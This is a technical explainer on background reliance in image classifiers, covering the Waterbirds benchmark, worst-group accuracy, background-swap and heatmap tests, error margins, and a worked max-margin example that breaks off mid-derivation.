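# Background reliance in image classifiers and how to obtain object-only decision rules from latent representations

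## What background reliance is, and what an object-only rule would be

An image classifier trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds will often label a gull "landbird" when the gull is in front of a forest, but may label the same gull correctly over the sea. This is called background reliance, because the classifier's label depends partly on what surrounds the object. It arises because labels and surroundings are correlated in training photographs, where gulls mostly appear over water and camels mostly on sand.

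High average accuracy on test images can hide the failure almost completely. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on bird pictures of this kind. Its average accuracy on new pictures was 97.3%, but it was only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background type. Newer models have the same weakness. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models on objects pasted onto backgrounds that ranged from closely related to wholly unrelated. Every model became less accurate as the background grew less related to the object, losing roughly 9 to 19 percentage points across the full range.

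A rule that determines the label from the object alone would remedy background reliance. Defining this rule exactly requires some terms, starting with those that describe how a network gets from an image to a label.

### From pixels to a label

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel. The *encoder*, which makes up nearly all of a modern network, turns that list into a much shorter one, the *latent representation* z. For ResNet-50, z has 2,048 entries. (Vision transformers, which cut the image into small square patches, also compute one vector per patch.) The *head* is the last layer, and it turns z into scores. With two classes a single score will do:

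score = w·z + b

Here w is a list of weights as long as z, w·z is the sum of each entry of z times its weight, and b is a constant. A positive score means "waterbird" and a negative score means "landbird". With more classes, the head has one set of weights per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. The *decision rule* is the whole function from image to label, or from z to label if the encoder stays fixed.

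As an oversimplified example, suppose one entry of z is +1 for webbed feet and −1 for perching feet, another is +1 for water in the picture and −1 for trees, and training produces weights of 1 and 1.5, with b = 0. A gull over the sea scores 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and is classified as a waterbird. In front of trees, it scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and is classified as a landbird, although the entry for its feet is unchanged.

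A classifier can come to rely on the background even when only its head is trained on skewed data. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) froze a ResNet-50 encoder trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of labelled photographs, and fitted only a new linear head, called a *linear probe*, on the skewed bird pictures. The probe reached 83.1% accuracy overall but only 60.2% on the worst combination of bird and background.

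The link between water and waterbirds is a *spurious correlation*, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training images but need not hold in use. The link is real in those images and often in the world too, but a bird's surroundings don't determine its species.

The correlation between object and background is *incomplete* if some training images break it, such as a few waterbirds on land. A rule that relies on the background gets those images wrong, and the errors count as evidence against it. If no training images break the correlation, it is *complete*. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates this with a training set in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that sorts the pictures by animal and one that sorts them by ground would both be perfect on this set. Held-out pictures from the same source could not distinguish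 the two classifiers either, but a single labeled picture of a cow in the desert would. Under complete correlation, therefore, the training labels cannot identify the object, and the information has to come from somewhere else.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The standard test bed for background reliance is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues built. They started with CUB, a collection of bird photographs, each with a species name and a pixel-level *mask* (a map of which pixels belong to the bird). They cut out every bird and pasted it onto a photograph from Places, a collection of scenes, to make a *composite*. Seabirds such as gulls and puffins and waterfowl such as mallards count as waterbirds, and every other species is a landbird. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds of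 each type have the matching background.

Images that share one combination of label and background type form a *group*. Waterbirds has four groups. *Just Train Twice* (2021) lists landbirds on land and waterbirds on water as the majority groups, and the two mismatched combinations as the *minority groups*. The image counts in the table below come from the supplement to *ExMap* (2024). The last two columns describe an invented classifier, with numbers chosen to resemble real results.

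| Group | Training | Validation | Test | Correct in test (invented) | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 | 2,244 | 99.5% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 | 1,917 | 85.0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 | 385 | 60.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 | 610 | 95.0% |
| All | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 | 5,156 | 89.0% |

*Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest of the four group accuracies, 60.0% for this classifier. The classifier labels 89.0% of all test images correctly. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training set, which raises the average to 97.5% because waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of that set and their errors barely affect the result. Averages from different papers are comparable only if they are calculated the same way. Darbinyan and colleagues report overall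 accuracy on the test set, which is probably one reason their 83.1% is so far below the earlier 97.3%, even though the two worst-group figures nearly agree.

Applied to the same table, a rule that uses only the background ("waterbird" if there is water, "landbird" otherwise) classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95%. On the balanced test set, it gets exactly half right, and its worst-group accuracy is zero.

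The validation and test sets are deliberately balanced, because a test set with the training proportions would hold too few mismatched birds to measure accuracy on them reliably. Sagawa and colleagues point out that in a typical application the validation set would be as skewed as the training set, which would make it harder to tune a method for its worst group. A method's good results on Waterbirds may therefore depend partly on the 599 mismatched validation images.

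In ordinary Waterbirds, bird type and background are incompletely correlated, with 240 training images that break the link. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) also uses a version with complete correlation, which has no minority-group images in training or validation and keeps the same balanced test set. The paper reports results for two vision-language models that were not trained on Waterbirds and classify an image by matching it to a written description. CLIP scores 74.5% on average and 51.3% on its worst group, and the more recent SigLIP 2 scores 72.4% and 50.9%. Both worst-group scores are close to the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes.

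### The object-only rule

Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Towards Context-Agnostic Learning Using Synthetic Data*, give a formal definition of the goal. They treat an image as the result of two separate choices. One is a point in an object space, for instance a traffic sign from a particular angle. The other is a point in a context space, which contains everything that might surround the sign. An observation function combines the two into an image, and the label depends on the object alone. A decision rule f is context-agnostic, or object-only, if a change of background never changes its output:

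f(object, background) = f(object, background′)

for every object and every pair of backgrounds. (Their own version compares probabilities, so that it also covers rules with some randomness in them.)

The condition alone is easy to meet, since a rule that returns "landbird" for every image meets it. Jin and Rinard therefore set the goal as the context-agnostic rule with the lowest risk, meaning expected loss. They also assume that two objects with different labels never produce the same image, which fails when the background hides the object. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, give the example of a matchstick whose flame is so bright that the stick disappears. The only evidence left is the flame, which an object-only rule cannot use. Context can also help recognition in milder ways. Jin and Rinard grant that stop signs are more common in cities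 than on highways, but argue that a good classifier should still recognise one on a highway.

The definition doesn't cover images with no object in them. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) includes photographs of bird feeders without a bird that four ImageNet classifiers all label "hummingbird". This is strong evidence of background reliance, but a rule could mislabel these photographs and still ignore the feeder whenever a bird is present.

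High accuracy does not prove that a rule is object-only, as the table has already shown for average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is a much better guide, but it is still not enough, because each CUB photograph appears in Waterbirds only once, on one background. The group figures therefore compare different birds, while the definition compares the same bird on different backgrounds. The test set also covers only four kinds of scene, so a rule that works on forests and lakes may still fail on snow. Conversely, an object-only rule can have poor worst-group accuracy because it confuses some species. But it should not do much better on waterbirds over water than on waterbirds over land, beyond chance differences between the two sets of birds.

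A rule's accuracy closely tracks its background dependence if the rule gets every object right on more than half of the possible backgrounds, because each remaining error is then a case where the background flipped the output. Jin and Rinard use this to bound the risk. With the two labels coded as +1 and −1, they take the rule's average output for each object over all backgrounds and measure how far individual outputs deviate from that average, using the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − output × average). The mean over objects and backgrounds is the context bias K, and the risk under the same loss lies between K/2 and K. For a bird that the rule gets wrong on one background in ten, the average output is 0.8 in the right direction, K is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and the risk is 0.2. Computing K requires no labels, but the assumption that the rule gets every object right on most backgrounds needs checking. A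 rule that always outputs "landbird" violates it, with K = 0 despite being wrong on every waterbird.

The output of an object-only rule may still change when the object changes. A sign turned to another angle is a different point in the object space, and blur on a bird, a new pose or a missing wing may also change the output, so an object-only rule can still be fragile. The latent representation may also change with the background. Let z and z′ be the representations of one bird on two backgrounds. The two scores differ by w·(z′ − z), which is zero whenever the head gives no weight to the direction in which z moved. Even if the scores differ, the decision is the same as long as they have the same sign. In the toy example, setting the weight on water and trees to zero yields an object-only rule, although z still fully encodes the scenery.

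A third mistake is to treat a heatmap centred on the object as proof of an object-only rule. A heatmap marks the image regions that contribute most to an output, but the classifier's head adds up contributions from the whole image. In the toy example, the feet contribute 1 in every picture of the gull, but the trees still outweigh them. Bersch and colleagues found this pattern in a real vision transformer, ViT-B/16. In the cases they call found-but-lost, many individual patches predict the right object but the final label is wrong. Heatmaps are also ambiguous. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) show a single feature's heatmap covering both a cougar and some wires. It became clear that the feature responded to the wires only when they altered the image to amplify the feature.

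### What belongs to the object

To apply the definition, someone must first divide the image into object and background. The division is obvious when the image was made by cutting out a gull and pasting it onto a lake, but it can be quite unclear in other images.

What counts as background depends on what the label means and what the classifier is for. A garden spider usually hangs in its web, but the web is not part of its body, and a garden spider on someone's hand is still a garden spider. It is therefore natural to treat the web as background, though a naturalist identifying spiders in the field may find its pattern useful. Skateboards usually appear with a person, who touches the board and often covers part of it. The person is background if the label names the board, but part of the object if the label is "skateboarding". The label "basketball" is ambiguous because it names both a ball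 and a game. *Corner Cases* (2025) lists basketball and volleyball among the ImageNet classes that a ConvNeXt network can predict when the object is absent. That is a failure if the label means the ball, but it may be acceptable if the label means the game.

The skateboard case also shows why "background" has to include other objects as well as scenery. In *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues count 2,209 images in the COCO-Stuff dataset with both a ski and a person, and 29 with a ski but no person. Those images can also carry a "person" label, so the person's pixels are background for "ski" and object for "person". A definition of background that leaves out other objects can miss large losses in accuracy. In UrbanCars, a dataset where both the scene and a second object correlate with the type of car, *ExMap* reports that an ordinarily trained network loses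 8.2 points of accuracy when only the scene is unusual, 14.2 when only the second object is, and 69.0 when both are.

Therefore, no single list of background features can be right for every label. Singla and colleagues found a network feature that probably detects mountains. It is background for the ImageNet classes ibex, marmot and ski, but essential for mountain, valley and volcano.

Researchers have tried, with mixed success, to write a rule for deciding whether a feature is spurious. Singla and Feizi first told crowd workers that a feature was spurious if one could remove it without changing the label. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, since a dog is still recognisable without visible legs. Singla and Feizi replaced this rule with one based on whether the feature is part of the object's definition, which counts limbs as part of the dog, and had five workers vote on each case.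 Singla and colleagues extended the vote to five features for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The majority judged 4,370 features to be part of the object and 630 not, including all five features for 15 classes.

*SpurLens* (2025) words the rule differently, in a prompt that asks whether one thing is part of another. The answer should be yes only if "you generally cannot have the second object without the first". In the worked examples, a handlebar is part of a bicycle and a collar is not part of a dog, which seems right. But the examples also treat soil as part of a plant pot, even though a pot can be empty. Taken literally, the wording would again exclude a dog's legs, because a dog can be missing a leg.

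These rules serve different purposes, and anyone who needs an object-only rule has to choose among them before any measurement means much. When a method uses masks, whoever drew the outlines has already made that choice. Without masks, a method that works on the latent representation gets its rule from the group labels, or from the images that someone picked as counterexamples to the correlation.

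## Testing whether a classifier uses the background

After deciding which pixels belong to the object, a tester can change the other pixels and see whether the classifier's label changes. There are four common tests. The tester can show the classifier the background without the object, show it the object on a neutral background, move the object to another background, or collect photographs of objects in places where they rarely appear. Only moving the object directly tests whether the classifier meets the definition of an object-only rule. The other tests help explain the result, and natural photographs help check whether findings from artificial images carry over to real ones.

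### Background alone

Bersch and colleagues removed the object from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the hole with plausible scenery, and ran classifiers on the edited images. Six representative models picked the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. The best of all 35 models ranked the missing object's class in their top five for about 40% of the images. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the missing one, roughly nine times the chance rate.

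Backgrounds can hold far more information than this. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) covers radar images of military and civilian vehicles. On the older of its two datasets, a network given only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide around a blacked-out centre reached 73.3% accuracy, about seven times chance.

A high score on this test shows that the background contains information about the label and that the classifier can extract it, but not that the background ever changes the predicted label when the object is present. Suppose the toy gull classifier's weight for feet were 2 instead of 1, while its weight for scenery stayed at 1.5. It would score an empty seascape 1.5 ("waterbird") and an empty forest −1.5 ("landbird"), so it would look heavily dependent on scenery. But a gull in the forest would score 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and a sparrow over water would score −2 + 1.5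 = −0.5, so both would still be labeled correctly.

It is also hard to remove an object without leaving clues about it. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) covered each object's bounding box with black or with strips of the surrounding scene. A network trained only on objects against black still scored about 23% on these images, where chance was 11%, probably because it had learned to use the size of the covered box. Filling the hole with a generative model hides the box, but the model may fill a hole in a picture of a flower with an insect. Bersch and colleagues had a person supervise each fill for reasons like this.

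### Object alone

Bersch and colleagues ran the opposite test, pasting cut-out objects onto black, white and a smooth random noise pattern. Accuracy was about 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs and varied little between the three backgrounds. They conclude that models rely mainly on the object but benefit from its context. That is probably right, though part of the drop may come from imperfect masks and hard cut-out edges, which all three versions share.

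Removing the background can reduce accuracy much more for some kinds of classifier than for others. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) examines diffusion classifiers, which use an image generator and choose the class description that lets it reconstruct the picture with the least error. With the background removed, the diffusion classifier's accuracy was 81.30%, lower than on unaltered images, while a baseline classifier reached 97.14% and lost almost nothing. The diffusion classifier adds up error over every pixel, so a large background can outweigh a small object.

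Good accuracy on a neutral background is weak evidence that a classifier uses only the object, because a neutral background contains no evidence against the correct label. In the original toy classifier, a gull on grey would have a scenery entry of 0 and a score of 1, which is correct. The same gull in the forest scores −0.5 and is misclassified, so the test has to include the forest background to detect the error.

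### The same object on another background

Xiao and colleagues made the swap into a standard measurement with ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect. They cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another image. In one version the new background comes from the same class, so a dog goes onto another dog's lawn. In the other it comes from a random class. The *background gap* is the difference in accuracy:

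background gap = accuracy on same-class backgrounds − accuracy on random-class backgrounds

Here are their figures for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and one on the nine broad classes only.

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a same-class background | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a random-class background | 76.3% | 75.6% |
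| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

The ImageNet network's accuracy is 19.9 points lower on the random-class composites than on the original photographs, but 13.9 of those points are already lost when the object is placed on a background of its own class. Rough edges and traces of the old background affect both kinds of composite, so subtracting the accuracy on one kind from the accuracy on the other removes most of their effect.

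Across the ten networks in the study, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues found that neither the number of classes nor the number of images explained much of the difference. They also found that more accurate networks extracted more information from backgrounds alone, yet had smaller gaps. *Time for a Background Check!* (Sehwag, Oak and colleagues, 2020) reported much the same pattern in 32 networks. These networks are now several generations old, but the two findings still show that a background-only score and a swap test can move in opposite directions.

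An object-only rule has to hold on every background, but the background gap is only an average. Xiao and colleagues also looked for the worst case and found that 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made the network output the background's class. This percentage depends heavily on how many backgrounds are tried, so it should be reported with that number. For example, if each background independently had a 2% chance of changing the predicted label, 50 backgrounds would change it at least once for 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64% of objects.

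### Grading the mismatch: ImageNet-OOC1k

ImageNet-9 treats a background as either matching or not. Bersch and colleagues built ImageNet-OOC1k, released in November 2026, to measure what happens in between. They needed a distance between an object and a background, and they took it from the heads of ten ImageNet classifiers. If u_i is the head's list of weights for class i, the distance between classes i and j is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists:

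D(i, j) = 1 − (u_i · u_j) / (‖u_i‖ ‖u_j‖)

The distance between two classes is small when a classifier scores them in similar ways. Putting the ten sets of distances on a common scale and averaging them places a hen close to other birds and a holster close to weapons. Each background is assigned the class of the object that used to be in it, and all other classes are ranked by their distance from that class. For a background that once held a hen, other birds therefore have low rank numbers and unrelated things have ranks near 1,000.

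The objects come from 12,321 cut-outs in 918 classes. For the main experiment, the authors chose 260 backgrounds, ten from each of 26 scene groups, and pasted up to four cut-outs per class onto each background. They placed each cut-out at a random position and scaled it to roughly half the width or height of the scene. This produced 953,862 composites.

The fall of 9 to 19 points already mentioned is the difference in accuracy between the 25 nearest ranks and the 25 farthest, and it averages 14.5 points over the 35 models. An object-only rule would have the same accuracy at every rank, apart from differences in how hard the cut-outs are. Adjusting for position, size, and the average difficulty of each background and each cut-out reduced the average fall to 9.9 points, but accuracy still clearly fell for every model.

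Eight of the tested models also helped to define the scale, which could make the result circular. Their accuracy fell by 15.4 points on average, but the accuracy of 21 models from unrelated families still fell by 13.3. When the scale was rebuilt from linear probes on three encoders originally trained without labels, the average fall was 12.0 points. Other measures of similarity gave different curves. With distances from WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy of concepts, accuracy fell and then rose again. The steady decline therefore holds for distance as image classifiers represent it, and one shouldn't expect it from just any intuitive ranking of how odd a scene looks.

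The decline is also an average over backgrounds. For 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy rose with distance, most often in scenes with people or human-made things. Nature scenes produced most of the strong declines. The authors don't know why, but they suggest that nature scenes create stronger expectations about what belongs in them. Testing a classifier on only a few kitchens and streets might well miss a reliance on the background that forests and lakes would reveal.

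### Small objects and objects off centre

Photographers tend to centre their subject and make it large. In ImageNet, the labelled object fills about half of the picture on average, so ordinary test images seldom show how a classifier handles a small object against a lot of background. To measure this, *Corner Cases* introduced Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, which it built by cropping each object's bounding box, shrinking it to one of three sizes, and placing it in the centre or the top right corner. The background is either the object's own scene, with the object removed, or a random one. The accuracies below are for ConvNeXt-Base, the strongest of the five networks tested.

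| Object's share of the image | Centre, own scene | Centre, random scene | Difference | Corner, own scene | Corner, random scene | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 59.62% | 20.15% | 39.47 | 50.14% | 14.98% | 35.16 |
| 9/64 | 74.42% | 50.81% | 23.61 | 70.05% | 46.47% | 23.58 |
| 1/4 | 79.82% | 67.43% | 12.39 | 76.54% | 60.92% | 15.62 |

The object's size matters much more than its position. A random scene lowers the network's accuracy about three times as much when the object fills a sixteenth of the image as when it fills a quarter. A second version of the dataset uses ten backgrounds with especially strong links to particular classes, such as basketball courts and bobsled runs. On this version, accuracy for the smallest centred objects fell from 57.4% to 8.2%.

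These differences lack a same-class control, so they are not background gaps in the ImageNet-9 sense. A bounding box also includes some of the original background, which blends into the object's own scene but clashes with a random one, and some of the 39 points must come from that clash. Still, the trend with size is large and easy to explain, because a smaller object leaves more of the image to the background. Anyone testing a classifier for distant animals or small parts should test it with objects at the sizes expected in use.

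### Natural photographs in unusual places

Composites always leave some doubt about whether the classifier reacted to the background or to the pasting. Real photographs avoid this problem. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal as a set of photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature app iNaturalist, divided into animals in common surroundings and animals in uncommon ones, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP models do worse on the animals in uncommon surroundings, and those in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) all lost more than 5 points.

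Some of this loss may not come from the background, because the two sets also contain different animals in different poses. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* also applies a method that isolates the object with a mask before classifying it. If the background caused the whole loss, masking should have removed it, but two of the models still lost about 10 and 6 points.

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tried to find the cause of each error. They note that CounterAnimal's photographs were divided partly by CLIP's own accuracy, so the uncommon set would be harder for CLIP in any case. For every misclassified photograph, they computed which image regions contributed most to the wrong label and checked whether those regions overlapped the animal or the background. One CLIP model got 32.1% of the common set and 46.6% of the uncommon set wrong. The background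 was responsible for 6.23% of the errors in the common set and 7.26% in the uncommon set, or 2.0% and 3.4% of all photographs in those sets. By this measure, the background explains only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. Most of the other errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar labelled "cheetah".

This is good evidence that background reliance doesn't explain the whole loss, but 1.4 points is probably too low an estimate of its share. When two cats look almost alike, a little grassland could switch the prediction from one to the other, even if most of the evidence for "cheetah" still comes from the spots. The method would count that error as a confusion between animals.

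Agarwal and colleagues built a benchmark, COVAR, to control what changes between images. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and had an image-editing model place each object in 20 settings, from beaches to kitchens, producing 33,000 images. Each image also has 11 altered versions that change the object's size, viewpoint, orientation or position. The same CLIP model was 23.8 points less accurate on the new backgrounds than on the original photographs. Depending on the class, the drop ranged from almost nothing to more than 50 points. Background-driven errors rose to 15.6% of all errors, and making the object smaller roughly doubled that share. The editing model may alter the object while repainting the scene, so COVAR's image pairs are less exactly matched than pairs made by pasting cut-outs onto new backgrounds.

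COVAR tests 18 models from the CLIP and SigLIP families, the best of which reached 65.2% accuracy on the new backgrounds. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but not fewer background-driven ones. Two CLIP models trained on the same data, ViT-L and the far larger ViT-bigG, were wrong on 40.3% and 38.4% of images. Multiplying each error rate by the share of errors that Agarwal and colleagues attribute to the background gives a background-driven error rate of 6.8% for both. In *From What to How* (2025), however, the scores of larger CLIP models better separated real members of a class from images that contain only a spurious cue. The two papers measure different things, so both results can be correct.

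The newest models tested in COVAR are SigLIP 2 encoders from 2025, and the newest in ImageNet-OOC1k, such as ConvNeXt V2 and BEiT-3, are from 2023. *ORIC* (2025) tests large vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, by asking them whether an object is present in a scene where it seems out of place. None of these benchmarks covers the multimodal models of late 2026. Better general ability doesn't guarantee that a model ignores the background, so anyone who wants to use one of these newer models as a classifier should run the swap test on it.

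### Why a heatmap on the object is not proof

Even an accurate heatmap, also called a saliency map, can't rule out that the background outweighs the object, as the toy classifier showed. Experiments also cast doubt on how accurate heatmaps are. Many people still use them to check for background reliance because they take minutes and require no new images.

*Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (Sielemann, Barner and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of positive importance that falls on the object, using classifiers trained on computer-generated images of 82 German traffic signs. Some training sets showed each sign in its usual surroundings, with wildlife warnings in the country and warnings about children in town, while others used random surroundings. With Kernel SHAP, a common method for computing importance, the share on the sign was only slightly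 higher after training with random surroundings, as expected: 0.659 versus 0.633 for ConvNeXt-Small, and 0.742 versus 0.731 for ResNet-50. A tester who accepted any network above 0.7 would pass the ResNet-50 trained on correlated backgrounds and reject the ConvNeXt-Small trained on random ones. With another method, GradCAM, the share for ConvNeXt-Small was lower after training with random surroundings (0.547) than with the usual ones (0.587), the opposite of the expected result.

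Other influences were at least as strong. Networks that had to distinguish only signs of one shape put 0.03 to 0.08 more of their importance on the sign, probably because they did not need the edge between sign and background to identify the shape. The study is limited because none of its networks failed badly. Even those trained with the usual surroundings lost only about a tenth of a point of accuracy when the surroundings became random.

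*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether heatmaps reveal a classifier's reliance on a watermark. The researchers trained networks to tell dogs from cats, using photographs with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images. These networks clearly used the watermark, because their AUROC (the chance that a random dog gets a higher dog score than a random cat) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both. The researchers trained other networks on images where the watermark was uninformative or absent. Five heatmap methods highlighted the watermark in all of these networks, including those that had never seen one in training. Whether the watermark was present in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance the heatmaps assigned to it, while whether it had been informative in training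 explained at most 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no information from the network, produced similar maps. If heatmaps mainly follow conspicuous edges, a map centred on a bird may reflect only the bird's edges, rather than the classifier's reliance on the bird.

A patch vector's position in the network also doesn't show where its information came from, because in a vision transformer every patch vector can take in information from every other patch. In *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026), covering the object reduced the class evidence in background patches by 52 to 53 points, so much of that evidence had come from the object. A patch on a bird can likewise carry information about the lake behind it. Some cues also occupy the same pixels as the object. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) mentions colour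 cast. If a gull in a forest is lit green, for example, a heatmap can't separate the colour cast from the texture beneath it.

*SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which presents a heatmap method, points out that a heatmap can highlight the target yet misrepresent what the classifier used, and that an accurate heatmap may highlight the background. Heatmaps are still good for suggesting which background features to swap, and the swap then shows whether the classifier uses them.

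### Accepting a repaired classifier

The main test of whether to trust a repaired Waterbirds classifier should be a paired swap. The tester takes cut-out birds that were not used in the repair, pastes each one at the same size and position onto several land and water scenes, and records the predicted labels. The *rate of changed predictions* is the share of pairs (one bird, two backgrounds) in which the labels differ, and it is zero for an object-only rule.

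This rate captures prediction changes that accuracy can miss. Suppose a classifier sees 100 birds, each shown once on land and once on water, and is 90% accurate on both backgrounds, so the background gap is zero. If it gets the same ten birds wrong both times, no prediction has changed, but if it gets ten wrong on land and a different ten wrong on water, the background has changed the predicted label of 20 of the 100 birds.

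Swapping backgrounds of the same type, such as one forest for another, also helps. If predicted labels change almost as often between two forests as between a forest and a lake, the classifier is sensitive to scenery in general, and the link between water and waterbirds may no longer be the main problem. When several background features are known, each needs its own swap, because a repair that weakens one shortcut can strengthen another.

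Some benchmarks measure changes in class scores instead of changes in predicted labels. *ConEx* (2026) uses synthetic bird images to measure background independence, the share of background objects whose removal lowers the target class's score by less than 5%. This measure can detect dependence on the background before any label changes. But a 4% fall can change a close decision and a 10% fall may change nothing, so the measure can complement the rate of changed predictions but not replace it.

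The test backgrounds must come from places that were not in the training data, because new photographs of familiar places are not enough. On its larger radar dataset, *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* reports 75.6% accuracy from the background alone in the scenes used for training and 6.9% in new scenes. Removing the background in the new scenes raised accuracy by 8 points, to 30.8%, so what the network had learned about the old backgrounds was lowering its accuracy there. A test limited to the old scenes would have missed this. The same concern applies to birds when both the repair and the test use composites from CUB and Places, as in one evaluation by Zaazou and Thomas. Testers should therefore set aside whole types of scene, such as snow or city streets, before the repair begins. Even then, two classifiers that agree on every available image can differ on an untested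 background.

The test should also include real photographs, because how the composites are made can change the result by more than the repair does. When *Corner Cases* replaces its bounding boxes with automatic masks, ConvNeXt-Base drops from 79.8% to 67.8% on the largest centred objects, with the background unchanged. A classifier repaired with composites may also have learned to detect pasted edges, which real photographs don't have. A few hundred photographs of ducks in woods and sparrows by the sea would reveal this. For the reasons discussed for CounterAnimal, the tester should match them to ordinary photographs by species, size and pose as far as possible.

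Anything else that depends on the encoder is also worth checking. After Zaazou and Thomas made CLIP's encoder ignore the backgrounds of birds, its ability to name scenes and other objects collapsed. This loss is acceptable if the encoder is used only to classify birds, but not if other programs share it.

### How precise the numbers are

The smallest groups in the Waterbirds test set have 642 images each. If a classifier gets 90% of such a group right, the standard error of that accuracy is

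√(0.9 × 0.1 / 642) = 0.0118, or about 1.2 points

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, about plus or minus 2.3 points. The true accuracy on birds and scenes of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 87.7% to 92.3%. Many published improvements in worst-group accuracy are smaller than that range. The matching groups in the validation set have only 133 images, so the margin there is 5.1 points.

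Testing two classifiers on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because the images that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If the repaired classifier is right on 30 images where the old one is wrong, and wrong on 15 where the old one is right, the improvement is 15/642 = 2.3 percentage points. The margin of error is about 2.0 points, just small enough to distinguish the improvement from zero. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a margin of about 3.3 points, which is too large to do so.

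The same arithmetic shows why nobody should tune on the test groups. With independent errors, the best score from 20 equally good settings would be on average about 1.9 standard errors above its true value, which is 2.2 points here. The actual inflation is smaller because the settings share the same test images, so their errors are correlated. Choosing on the validation groups and running the test once avoids the problem. If the intended use has no labelled minority-group images, the tuning shouldn't use any either.

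If none of 642 birds changes its predicted label when the background is swapped, the true rate of changed predictions could still be as high as about 3/642, or 0.5%, at 95% confidence. Pasting each bird onto more backgrounds reduces the margin of error less than the number of images suggests, because a bird that is hard to recognise is hard on most backgrounds. Ten composites of each bird make 6,420 images, but if the correlation between results for the same bird is 0.5, they are equivalent to only 6,420 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1,170 independent images. The margin at 90% accuracy is then 1.7 percentage points, instead of the 0.7 calculated by treating all the images as independent.

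## Why training favours rules that use the background

In Waterbirds, the bird's body determines the label, so an object-only rule could classify every training image correctly. Ordinary training still produces rules that depend on the background, for three connected reasons. Using the background lowers the average loss. The background is often easier to extract from an image than the object. And once the background predicts the label for most training images, little gradient is left for learning the object.

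The effect on average loss is clearest when the object is hard to see. Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and reeds hide half of a bird. The visible half makes "waterbird" three times as likely as "landbird". Because 95% of the training backgrounds match the bird, water is 19 times as common behind a waterbird as behind a landbird. A lake behind the bird therefore raises the odds of "waterbird" to 57 to 1, while a forest lowers them to 3 to 19, which makes "landbird" the better guess. Both guesses minimise the expected loss on images like the training images. In the test set, where bird type and background are unrelated, guessing "landbird" for the forest picture would be wrong three times out of four.

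This explanation is incomplete, because classifiers also rely on the background when the bird is in plain view and the scenery adds no information about the label. A small example shows how that happens.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose two numbers describe each image, an object feature and a background feature. The object feature equals the label y, which is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The background feature is 5y in every training image, where the factor of 5 represents the larger area backgrounds usually cover. A linear head with weights w = (w₁, w₂) gives the score w₁·y + w₂·5y. The *margin* of an image is its score times its label, so it is positive when the answer is correct. Since y² = 1, every training image has the margin w₁ + 5w₂.

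The weights (1, 0) use only the object and (0, 1/5) use only the background, and both give every image a margin of 1. Gradient descent chooses between such rules in a predictable way. If some linear rule gets every training image right, training on cross-entropy (the usual classification loss) gradually turns the weights towards the *max-margin rule*. This is the rule with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest w₁² + w₂², that gives every image a margin of at least 1. The shortest vector with w₁ + 5w₂ = 1 points in the direction (1, 5), so

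w = (1, 5)/26

The object contributes 1/26 to the margin and the background contributes 5 × 5/26 = 25/26. If the background flips, the margin becomes 1/26 − 25/26 = −24/26, so the rule misclassifies the image. The squared norm of this rule is 1/26, compared with 1 for the object-only rule.

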